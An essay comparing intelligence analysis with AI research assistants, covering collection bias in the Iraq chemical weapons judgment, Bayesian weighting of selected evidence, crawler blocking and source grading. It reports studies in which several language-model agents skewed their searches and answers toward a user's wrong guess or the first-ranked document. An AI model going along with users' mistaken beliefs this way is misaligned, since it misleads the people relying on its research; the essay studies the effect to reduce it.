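# What intelligence analysis teaches about source selection bias in AI research assistants

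## How evidence reaches a decision maker through an agency or an AI assistant

Intelligence analysts judge what is happening, or is likely to happen, from incomplete and sometimes false information, for someone who has to decide what to do. Governments maintain large agencies for this work. An AI research assistant does a related job for anyone who types in a question. It is a language model system that searches for sources, selects and reads some of them, and writes a cited summary. In both cases, the decision maker sees a short document that depends on many earlier choices about what to look for, what to read and what to leave out. Those choices can bias the document even if every sentence in it is true. Agencies have struggled with this problem for decades and have had some famous failures, most notably the judgment before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

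In *AI and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision makers delegate sensing because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or look at its missiles themselves. They also delegate sense-making because they lack the capacity to process what is collected. The user of an AI assistant delegates both too, because she does not have time to open the web pages herself, although she could. Delegating both leaves a person with nothing to compare the answer with, whereas someone who delegates only the sense-making still has the raw material and can use it to dispute the interpretation.

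A source is anything that information comes from, such as a recruited official, a satellite, a newspaper or a web page. A report is one piece of information as recorded by a source or by someone passing it on, so a single source can produce many reports. Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the evidence someone sees is not a fair sample of the evidence that exists. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone puts out to deceive. Selection bias can arise even when nobody is lying, but a liar who understands how evidence is selected can exploit it.

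### The two pipelines

CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. The first is often called tasking. The official description in *How the IC Works* adds evaluation. In practice, the steps overlap, and an impatient official may want a raw report before any analyst has worked on it. An AI assistant follows a comparable sequence. It turns the question into search queries, searches an index, ranks the results, reads some of them, writes, and attaches citations.

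Suppose the question is whether a foreign government is about to restrict exports of a metal that factories at home depend on. At the tasking stage, officers list what they know about the issue and what they need to find out, then plan how to get it. No one looks for information that was left off the list. An AI assistant does the equivalent in seconds when its model rewrites the user's question as a few short queries, and the wording of those queries strongly affects what it finds. A query containing the word "ban" returns pages about bans, but it can miss trade statistics for a month in which shipments went out as usual, because they may not contain the word. Queries in English return mostly English pages, so they work poorly for following a ministry that publishes in another language.

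An agency can collect information only where it has access, so it hears from the ministry in which it has recruited someone but not from the one next door. A search engine's access is limited too, because it searches an index, a stored catalogue of pages that its crawling programs copied earlier, rather than the live web. The index may lack articles behind a paywall, sites that block crawlers and documents that nobody put online, and more careful work at a later stage can't recover them.

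Both pipelines then have to narrow down far too much material. Agencies translate, transcribe and sort it. A June 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a National Security Agency program that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages. Analysts use it to sort through millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the small fraction that is relevant. For an AI assistant, a search engine ranks candidate pages by how well they match the query, usually along with other signals such as how recent a page is or how many sites link to it. It passes only the top ten or twenty to the assistant, which in practice never sees the page in fortieth place. A page can match the query well without being true, and publishers who want readers write their pages to match.

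The remaining material goes to an analyst or to the language model. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many systems cut long documents into passages and pass along the ones that look most relevant to the query. This tends to preserve a headline figure but may drop a qualification that appears sixty pages later. According to *How the IC Works*, analysts then spot gaps in what they have and turn them into requirements for more collection. Similarly, many assistants read their first results before writing new queries. Further searching can correct an early omission or make it worse. If the first article happened to be about delayed export licenses, the next queries may well look for more delayed licenses.

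The last stage is the document itself, which for an agency is finished intelligence such as the President's Daily Brief. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". An AI assistant's citations partly address this problem. They let the user check that a page supports a sentence, but they give no information about the pages that were not cited. Some products also let the user open a log of the queries and the pages visited, which shows part of the reading stage but not what the index lacked or why one page outranked another.

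A careful reader can therefore check every citation in a summary, find each one accurate, and still come away with a wrong picture, because the summary doesn't show what was left out. It also doesn't show how much evidence there was to choose from, which matters a great deal.

### How much one piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far a piece of evidence ought to move someone who is deciding between two hypotheses. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article from the CIA's own archive, presents it in a simplified notation that comes down to one line:

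R = P × L

P is the prior odds, before the evidence, and R is the revised odds after it. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The article's example is an experiment in which college students judged the odds after each draw of a poker chip, so that researchers could compare their judgments with the theorem's answers.

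On the export question, an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that restrictions are coming, a probability of 20 percent. Then a report arrives that a metal trader's export license is late. In this example, any given trader has a 0.6 chance of a late license if restrictions are coming and a 0.2 chance if they are not, since licenses sometimes run late anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, so the revised odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent.

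That calculation assumes that someone picked one trader and reported whatever he said. Suppose instead that there were ten traders, each with the same independent chance of a delay, and that the chain between them and the analyst passes on a delay if it finds one and otherwise nothing. The chance of finding at least one delay among the ten is almost exactly 1 if restrictions are coming, and still 0.89 if they are not. The analyst reads the same sentence as before, but the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.12 and the probability of restrictions rises from 20 percent to only 22.

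The error can be larger. Suppose two of the ten licenses were late and eight were on time. Each late license multiplies the odds by 3 and each on-time license halves them, so the ten answers together have a likelihood ratio of 9/256, which brings the odds to about 1 to 114, a probability below 1 percent. An analyst who saw all ten answers would think restrictions very unlikely, while one who saw only the selected report and took it for a random one would think them nearly as likely as not.

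So the likelihood ratio must be that of this evidence reaching this reader, which depends on how the chain selects evidence. A reader who does not know the selection rule cannot work out the ratio, however good the citation. The same problem affects methods that compare hypotheses without arithmetic, such as analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each item of evidence with several rival explanations.

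The CIA has long been interested in Bayes' rule. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick argued that strategic warning was a natural use for it, because warning requires estimating the odds of imminent attack against no attack. He proposed testing the rule's usefulness by replaying past crises with only the evidence available before the outcome was known. This is a sensible test of how analysts weigh evidence, but a weaker test of the whole pipeline, because the old files contain only what the agency managed to collect at the time.

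### What the CIA uses now

American intelligence agencies now run AI assistants themselves, so the comparison between the two is more than an analogy. In 2023 Randy Nixon, then director of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, confirmed that the agency was building a chatbot to summarize publicly available material with citations, according to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using the resulting system, called Osiris. It comes close to the definition of an AI research assistant, since it writes annotated summaries of unclassified data that is public or commercially available and has a chatbot for follow-up questions.

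The Aspen Institute (2024) described the material that Osiris summarizes as "itself the result of AI-powered workflows". Software has already done some of the processing before the language model starts, so the analyst may be reading the output of two rounds of machine selection. But the institute also credits the system with decades of human expertise and curated data, which an assistant on the open web does not have. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune the same month that models can be biased and narrowly focused, which he called the "rabbit hole" problem.

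The CIA's plans for AI have since grown. In a speech on April 9, 2026, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* (The Decoder) reports that the projects covered areas such as data processing and translation, so not all of them involved analysis. Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would join the agency's analytic platforms. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that they will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's standards for analysis, and flag trends for human analysts to review. Ellis insisted that they would not do the analysts' thinking. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

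Semafor makes a stronger claim about the machine-written report than Defense One does. Defense One quotes Ellis as saying only that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written with no human involvement, and that the coworkers are two years away. Neither outlet gives the report's subject, its source material, or the checks it passed, so it is hard to tell whether the CIA has automated the whole process from sources to document or just the drafting.

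Since then, the agency has emphasized speed in its own statements. In prepared remarks on June 30, Director John Ratcliffe spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, but maintained that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). Standards for checking the results are less advanced, at least in public. According to the June article in The Cipher Brief, Ellis said analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them.

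Some people inside the profession would go further and drop the five-step cycle. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose teams of humans and AI systems that collect, analyze and disseminate intelligence all at once. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen are a former CIA official and two of the agency's strategists, writing in a personal capacity. In the second phase of their plan, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps". This is alarming from the standpoint of selection bias unless someone labels the added data very clearly, because it could hide gaps in the evidence that an analyst could otherwise notice.

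An intruder may see selection more easily than a reader can. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analyzing open-source material. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, does not identify the system as Osiris. He quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who said that anyone who can see what analysts search for gets a good look at American "priorities and blind spots". An intruder with that information would also know where to plant material for analysts to find.

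### Where the comparison is weak

Much of what an agency handles is secret. It often has one or two sources on a question, and it has to hide who they are, even from the official who reads the result. An assistant working from the web may have thousands of pages, many of them copies of one another, and no reason to conceal any of them. Agency practices for describing a source without naming it are mostly irrelevant to an assistant, since it can link to the page. The contrast largely disappears for Osiris, because it works from public and commercial material too.

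A case officer, who recruits and runs human sources, can meet a source for years, ask how he knows what he claims to know, and test him with a question the officer can already answer. An AI assistant can't question a web page this way, but it can find and compare a hundred other items from the same publisher in less time than an officer needs to arrange a meeting. It is unclear how much of the officer's craft carries over to an assistant, and there is little to go on. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) observes that work on improving intelligence with AI has focused on analysis.

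Agencies and AI assistants differ most in the opponents they face. An agency worries about a few hostile intelligence services, each of which may spend years and a lot of money deceiving that agency in particular. The web has some of these too, but its publishers are mostly companies, campaigners, governments and marketers who want people to find their pages and believe them. Few of them target a particular reader, and most of what they publish is probably true, if incomplete. An assistant that treated them all as hostile would have almost nothing left to read. Treating them as neutral would also be a mistake, because a company chooses to publish a page about its own product, while a customer who had a bad experience may never have written one.

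## How the pattern of searching can look like a pattern in the world

Investigators can create selection bias by looking harder in one place or month than in another, even when the publishers of their sources have no agenda. This is collection bias. It is easy to miss when the amount of searching changes over time, because the extra findings look like new developments. American intelligence agencies appear to have made this mistake in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons.

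### The tanker trucks

For a decade after the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies believed that Iraq could restart chemical weapons production quickly, but they had no evidence that it had done so on a large scale. In October 2002, they judged that Iraq was again producing mustard gas and nerve agents. They also judged that it probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, up from their earlier estimate of 10 to 100 tons, with much of it added in the past year. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed.

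In 2004 President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to find out what had gone wrong. In the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, *Case Study*, the commission traced the judgment about production mainly to satellite images of trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. The reasoning had four steps:

1. Images showed "Samarra-type" tanker trucks, a distinctive model, at suspect weapons sites.
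2. Iraq had regularly used such trucks for chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so their presence indicated chemical weapons.
3. The trucks were involved on such a scale that Iraq must already have distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To have done that, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year, the period in which analysts had been seeing the trucks.

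The whole chain of reasoning depends on step 2, but the analysts did not account for that step's uncertainty in their conclusion. Their other indicators, such as graded topsoil at one site and security arrangements they associated with the Special Republican Guard, were even more ambiguous. After the war, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, reexamined the Al Musayyib Barracks, one of the most suspicious-looking sites. Using inspections and interviews with former commanders, it concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and logistics. The commission pointed out that tanker trucks might also have been there to supply water or fight fires.

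Collection bias entered at step 3, which depends on how many trucks there were. Until 2000, American imagery of Iraq had mainly supported military operations in the no-fly zones. In 2001 and 2002 the agencies more than doubled their imagery collection against Iraqi weapons programs, and in March 2002 they expanded coverage of Baghdad and suspect sites. Analysts began to notice more truck traffic that month, and some did not know that the coverage had changed. The commission, which admitted it was simplifying a little, attributed the rise to American satellites photographing the trucks' usual sites more often, rather than to Iraq using the trucks more.

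The extra coverage misled analysts most at sites that satellites had not regularly photographed before. If a site had appeared in regular images for years, an increase in trucks there could reflect a change in Iraqi behavior. But the expanded coverage also included ammunition depots that nobody had previously connected with weapons of mass destruction, and analysts had no record of normal activity at these depots to compare against. At one of them, Al Musayyib, analysts confidently reported that truck activity had expanded, although trucks could have been coming and going just as often for years.

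The commission could not rule out that the judgment rested partly on the increase in collection, and it thought the confusion had likely contributed to the mistake. Its public finding gives no counts of images or sightings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the apparent rise was real. Even a real rise would not have justified the conclusion, since the additional trucks could have been carrying water too.

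The commission blamed poor communication between the people who collected the images and the people who interpreted them. One of its remedies was to appoint mission managers to coordinate collection and analysis on important targets such as Iran or North Korea. President Bush endorsed 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations in June 2005, according to Colby and Baker (2014) in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. They describe the commission's considerable influence on the reforms that followed, but that influence doesn't show whether analysts now understand collection any better. The same error should be easier for an AI research assistant to avoid, because the system that writes the summary also runs the searches and could report how thoroughly it looked.

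### Counts, rates and silence

Suppose a tanker truck is at a depot on 10 percent of days, and each image shows the depot on a different day, chosen without regard to trucks. Twenty images will yield about 2 sightings and fifty images about 5. Someone who sees only the number of sightings will think that traffic has more than doubled. Dividing the sightings by the number of images gives about 10 percent both times.

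The likelihood ratio shows how much the missing denominator matters. Say an analyst has five sightings and wants to know whether trucks now come on 25 percent of days or still on 10 percent. If the sightings come from n images, the likelihood ratio in favor of a rise is

L = (0.25 / 0.10)^5 × (0.75 / 0.90)^(n − 5)

The second factor shrinks with every image that shows no truck. If the five photographs that show a truck came from a set of 20 images, L is about 6, which is decent evidence of a rise. If the same five came from a set of 50, L is about 1/37, which is strong evidence against one.

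A rate can also mislead if the mix of sites changes. Suppose trucks come to the old sites on 10 percent of days and to some busier depots, never photographed before, on 30 percent. Twenty images of the old sites would give 2 sightings. Adding thirty images of the depots would give 9 more, so the overall rate would rise from 10 to 22 percent although nothing had changed at any site. The analyst has to compare each site with earlier images of the same site, so the first images of the depots cannot show an increase.

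The same arithmetic shows when an absence of reports counts as evidence. If trucks come on 10 percent of days, the chance that n images all miss them is 0.9^n, which is 59 percent for five images, 12 percent for twenty and about half a percent for fifty. Five empty images are therefore weak evidence that trucks don't use the depot, while fifty make regular visits very unlikely. More generally, if a search has probability d of finding something that exists and never gives false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − d. When the search had little chance of succeeding, d is close to zero and the odds barely change.

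American collection on Iraqi chemical weapons was that kind of search. There was little human intelligence, and much of it was bad. In December 2002 the CIA reported "low confidence" in the agencies' ability to monitor the program. A lack of reports about production was thus weak evidence that there was none, and it was not evidence of hidden production either, because 1 − d can never be greater than 1. Some analysts nevertheless treated information that contradicted their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons, according to the commission, so very little could have changed their minds.

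### When the question shapes the search

In the example of the ministry that may restrict exports of a metal, suppose an assistant runs four queries in January and finds two articles about late export licenses. In March, after an upgrade, it runs ten and finds five. If it wrote that reports of delays had more than doubled, it would repeat the mistake about the trucks. It would make the same mistake if it reported an increase that came from its search engine adding a trade journal that covers licensing closely. The number of hits depends on how often licenses are late, but also on how many queries the assistant ran, what the index holds and what people write about, which rarely includes licenses that arrive on time.

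A user's beliefs can also influence the model's search queries. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with ten models and invented collections of 19 to 29 documents. A typical question asked who had written a fictional set of tables, and equal numbers of documents supported the right person and a wrong one. In one condition, the model received only the question. In another, the user added that she believed the wrong person had written the tables but was not sure, and asked the model to check. The model could search or open documents up to eight times in total before answering.

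The table shows, in percentage points, how much worse each model did when the user offered the wrong guess. The middle column shows how much less often searches returned at least one document against the guess, and the last column shows how much less often the model opened one. Small negative numbers are changes too slight to distinguish from chance.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Fall in finding counter-evidence | Fall in opening it |
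|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its answers were missing, and unevenly so. Three of the other nine were unaffected, so the problem is avoidable, at least on a task this simple. The rest failed at different points. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, which is collection bias in the strict sense. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened it about as often as before and still gave more wrong answers, so better searching alone would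 not have fixed them.

It is less clear why the GPT-5.6 models found so little. They may have searched for confirmation, or they may just have copied the suggested name into the query, and a simple keyword search then returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu could not tell which explanation was right. The effect may be smaller with a modern web search engine, which matches meaning as well as words. The documents in their study were also only about 17 words long, much shorter than a normal web page.

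An unlucky start can have a similar effect even if the user has no opinion. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten earlier searches along an unproductive path, then measured how often they found a productive one. Qwen3-Next found one every time with no history, 87 percent of the time after an equally long history of irrelevant searches, and 23.5 percent of the time after the unproductive searches. Seven other models dropped by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the irrelevant history, and MiniMax M2.5 did not drop.

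### What the ranking puts first

Every search engine ranks some result first, and an assistant may stop reading soon after it. Xiao and Yu gave models a first page with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document, then swapped the order of the first two. When the document supporting the wrong answer was on top, nine of the ten models gave that answer more often, with increases ranging from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. The result for Fable 5 was inconclusive. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

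The comparison is loose because the two setups differ in more than the need to search. But the results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that order may affect answers by influencing whether the model opens the right document. When the wrong document came first, Opus never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it also opened the right one. In the 142 trials where it left the right document unopened, it chose the wrong answer 43 percent of the time.

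*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a test on real medical studies. The test used 200 questions from published systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies between them, and scored each study from −1 to 1 by whether it reported a decrease or an increase in the outcome. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched the same studies in different orders. Putting one side first instead of the other changed the average score of the studies they read by 0.24. The effect was larger for Open Deep Research, a public research agent, on 36 tasks from a collection of arguments about disputed claims, where the average score of its first two documents changed by 0.58. After four rounds, 64 percent of the paired runs were using different queries, although each pair had started with the same one.

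Finding out which way a commercial ranking leans requires comparing its output with something else. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through Google, Bing and six AI search products: ChatGPT with GPT-5 Instant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity's Sonar, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. They built the queries from American search trends in July and August 2025, related questions and a set of controversial ones. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional engines showed an average of 10.3 on their first page. Of all the domains returned, 37 percent came only from the AI products, 38 percent came from both groups, and about a quarter came only from Google or Bing.

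So a user who relies on one kind of engine misses much of what the other would have shown, but this does not establish which sample is fairer. Where the two kinds overlapped, the AI products most often cited the site that Google or Bing had ranked first. All of them except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites. The AI products also tended to cite pages that were easier to read, needing about 14.6 years of schooling on average, compared with 18.2 for pages from Google and Bing. This difference was modest, since the two distributions of reading level never differed by more than about 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the citations shown to users, so they could not tell whether the search engine or the language model chose them. Models also favor some named publishers over others because of how they evaluate sources.

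Software of this kind can also affect the analyst's habits. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that analysts must account for the selection effects built into their digital tools. He thinks platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder to keep up deeper understanding and to hold back when the evidence is thin. These pressures come from the structure of the system and rarely cause an immediate, noticeable error. The truck case fits this quite well, because sightings on a map are easy to read and easy to brief, while a record of how often the satellite passed over is dull and somebody has to ask for it.

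### What the index leaves out

A search tool can't rank a page that isn't in its index, and a growing number of pages are missing because publishers refuse to let AI companies copy them. Publishers usually do this with robots.txt, a public file listing the parts of a site that crawling programs should stay out of. Compliance is voluntary, and Press Gazette notes that AI companies can ignore the file or get the text through third parties, and that publishers sometimes make errors in it.

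Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to refuse AI crawlers, so the publishers that refuse are not a random sample. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of reputable sites used it to bar at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The gap was much smaller for active blocking, in which the server turns a crawler away whatever the file says. Both of the Anthropic crawlers tested were blocked by 16.9 percent of reputable sites and 9.8 percent of misinformation sites.

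A hypothetical index starts with 100 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites. If every site that bars any AI crawler also bars the one that feeds this index, 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites remain, so misinformation sites make up 69 percent of the index. If only active blocks keep the crawler out, 83 reputable sites and 90 misinformation sites remain, and the share is 52 percent. The share varies this widely because it depends on which crawler the assistant relies on and whether that crawler obeys robots.txt.

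Most of the published counts cover crawlers that gather text for training models, not those that look up pages to answer questions. According to Search Engine Journal, BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 62 percent of 100 leading news sites in the United States and Britain blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses for training. But FT Strategies found that while 39 of the large publishers it studied fully blocked GPTBot, only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler. *News Publishers Are Increasingly Blocking AI Bots*, a write-up by the marketing company Stan Ventures, puts the share of major publishers that block at least one live-search crawler at about 71 percent. Most of them could still admit the crawler that a given assistant uses. An assistant built on an ordinary search index probably loses less, since few publishers are willing to disappear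 from Google.

These counts need denominators as much as the truck sightings did. For example, the share of sites that block CCBot, the crawler for the public web archive Common Crawl, depends on which sites are counted, so three very different figures can all be correct. The share is 75 percent among BuzzStream's leading news sites and 41.3 percent among the sites in IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's technical standards body. It is 16.3 percent in a sample of 7,248 of the world's most visited sites by Thunderbit, a software company.

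Evidence on languages is thinner. Thunderbit reports that 88 percent of German news sites and 80 percent of French ones block at least one AI crawler, while no Russian ones do. This is a vendor's count, and the national samples may be small. If it is roughly right, an assistant that depends on AI crawlers can access Russian news sites more freely than German ones, and its summary of European opinion would be lopsided even before it ranked any sources.

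It is uncertain how much the refusals by reputable publishers affect what users see. Zhang and colleagues compared the credibility of cited news sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Four of the six AI products scored between Google and Bing. Gemini and ChatGPT fell outside that range, and Gemini scored low partly because it relies heavily on Wikipedia, which the raters mark down. So by the summer of 2025 the refusals had not obviously lowered the credibility of the citations, on questions that were mostly about entertainment, society and sports. Results might be worse for a question about an obscure ministry's licensing policy, because far fewer sites cover it and losing two or three would matter.

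### What an assistant can do about it

The easiest remedy is to log every query, including those that found nothing. Each entry would record the exact words, the date, the search engine, the number of results, the pages opened and the pages that failed to load. The summary could then include the total number of queries, for example by stating that three of twelve turned up late licenses. Storage costs almost nothing, but few people will read a long log, and the log is a target for intruders, like the American system breached in 2026. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls for American analytic standards to cover "prompt traceability", which would presumably require a similar log.

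A more detailed log allows a statistical correction. Xiao and colleagues recorded the probability that the agent would pick each document at each step, and used it to estimate the average score of all the documents, read and unread:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

N is the number of documents available and K is the maximum number of search rounds. Before the search, a separate model predicts a score m for every document, and m̄ is the average prediction. Each document the agent reads has a true score Y, and the sum adds up the prediction errors. The probability of picking that document is p, and s is the probability that the search would last that long. Dividing by p gives extra weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose, since they represent similar documents that it passed over. If the probabilities are right and no document has a zero chance, the estimate is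 correct on average. But it is very noisy when the agent reads only a few documents, so Xiao and colleagues pull it part of the way back toward m̄.

On the medical questions, this reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.158 and made the result 39 percent less sensitive to the order of the studies. Without the pull toward m̄, the correction did slightly worse than a plain average of the studies read. With Open Deep Research, the error fell from 0.573 to 0.229, but the predictions alone had an error of 0.240, so most of that gain did not come from the logged probabilities. The method also requires a complete list of the available documents and the odds of choosing each one, and a commercial search engine normally supplies neither.

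For questions about change over time, a better remedy is for the assistant to search a fixed set of sources in the same way each time. For the export question, it might run the same five queries every Monday in the same ten trade papers and customs databases, count how many of the ten reported delays, and compare that with earlier weeks. This would give it a consistent baseline, which American analysts had for the regularly photographed sites but not for Al Musayyib. A fixed set misses whatever appears somewhere new, so the assistant still needs open-ended searching, but it must keep those finds out of the trend. The set also shrinks as websites close, move behind paywalls or block the crawler. There seems to be no published trial of this routine with AI assistants, but the arithmetic and cases like Iraq are a fairly solid basis for such a simple method.

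The assistant can also write queries for the rival hypothesis. If the user asks whether restrictions are coming, it should search for licenses granted on time and record shipments as well as delays. In the condition where the user offers a wrong guess, Xiao and Yu tried instructing the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis and, separately, to open at least one source for each candidate answer.

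Both GPT-5.6 models became more accurate as they found or opened more counter-evidence. Telling Qwen3-Next to read both sides barely helped, but telling it to look for contrary evidence raised its accuracy by 23 points. GLM-5 gained 30 points from the same instruction, although it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. MiniMax M2.5 did open more, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. These tests were exploratory, so developers would have to repeat them on their own model before relying on either instruction.

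Removing the user's guess before the search starts might be simpler. Six of the nine models did much better in the condition without a guess, which approximates this approach. But correct guesses generally improved accuracy, so an assistant that always discarded them would lose some help from users who know their subject.

*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes competing hypotheses part of the search. Its system, HypoSearch, first checks whether a question is open enough to need several lines of inquiry. If so, it writes several hypotheses, starts a separate search from each one and compares the results. This prevents one early article from directing the whole search, but four hypotheses require roughly four times as much searching at that stage. The method also helps only if one of the hypotheses is the true explanation or close to it.

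Finally, the assistant can state what it could not reach. Xiao and colleagues give a formula for how much this might matter. Suppose that documents score between −1 and 1, that the reachable ones average θ, and that a share ρ of all documents is out of reach. The true average then lies between

(1 − ρ)θ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ + ρ

If the reachable documents average 0.4 in favor of restrictions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 30 percent of all documents are out of reach, the true average could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.58, so even its direction is not quite certain. These bounds are the narrowest possible without assumptions about the missing documents, and they are often too wide to be of much use. Someone who knows why the documents are missing can narrow the bounds, for instance if the paywalled trade press has usually agreed with the free press in the past.

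Knowing ρ is the hard part. An assistant can count the pages that failed to load and name the languages it did not search in, but it cannot count documents that nobody published or that its search engine never indexed. It would therefore have to try several values of ρ and report how the answer changes. On the export question, the largest gap may be the ministry's file of pending licenses, which is not on the web.

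## Grading sources and reports

Even a fair search returns documents that deserve different amounts of trust. On the export question, the results might include a statement from the ministry, an article in a trade journal, and a post by someone who says he is a customs broker. Intelligence agencies have a standard way to record how far to trust each report, which is to give it two grades, one for the source and one for the information in it.

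British naval intelligence developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it, usually called the Admiralty Code. The table shows the labels the US Army was using when *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested them.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| Completely reliable (A) | Confirmed by other sources (1) |
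| Usually reliable (B) | Probably true (2) |
| Fairly reliable (C) | Possibly true (3) |
| Not usually reliable (D) | Doubtfully true (4) |
| Unreliable (E) | Improbable (5) |
| Reliability cannot be judged (F) | Truth cannot be judged (6) |

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, as with a source who has never reported before, so they are not the worst grades.

Source reliability is an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. Information credibility is the probability that a particular report is true, given everything else the agency knows. The grades are separate because a good source can repeat a false rumor and a habitual liar can tell the truth. With a single grade, a reader could not tell whether a low mark meant a bad source or a surprising claim. The difference matters because a surprising claim from a good source is often worth following up,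 while an unsurprising one from a bad source may be worth nothing.

The credibility scale has a built-in weakness because the grader compares the report with what the agency already believes. Suppose an analyst thinks restrictions are 80 percent likely, or odds of 4 to 1. A report then arrives from someone who would predict restrictions whether or not they were coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the estimate. But because it fits the analyst's view, it gets a 2, "probably true". If the analyst treats that grade as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, they count the same belief twice, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

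### How consistently people use the grades

People find it hard to keep the two grades apart. Samet summarizes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had both grades. Among those that did, 87 percent had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 percent were B2. Some matching is reasonable, since good sources should be right more often, but readers learn little from a grade that three quarters of these reports received. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that graders like B2 because it marks a report as valuable without sounding overconfident. In a follow-up to the 1968 study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answer about one time in seven on reliability and about half the time on credibility. A flow diagram of simple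 questions did not help them.

Samet gave written tasks to 37 Army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course, and repeated most of the tasks two weeks later. Only ten captains treated the scales as independent, as the field manual instructed. The other 27 assumed that a report with a high grade on one scale probably had a high grade on the other. When the captains had to choose between two conflicting reports based on the grades alone, they chose the one with the higher credibility grade 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

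The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each pair of grades was true. On average they gave 0.96 to A1, 0.81 to B2 and 0.14 to E5. A confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) got 0.75, while an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5) got 0.38. They largely agreed on how to rank the pairs but not on what the words meant. Their estimates for "fairly reliable" (C) ran from 0.40 to 0.80, and at least one captain gave 0.70 to "not usually reliable". An officer who grades a source C may therefore mean that 40% of its reports are true, and his reader may think that 80% are.

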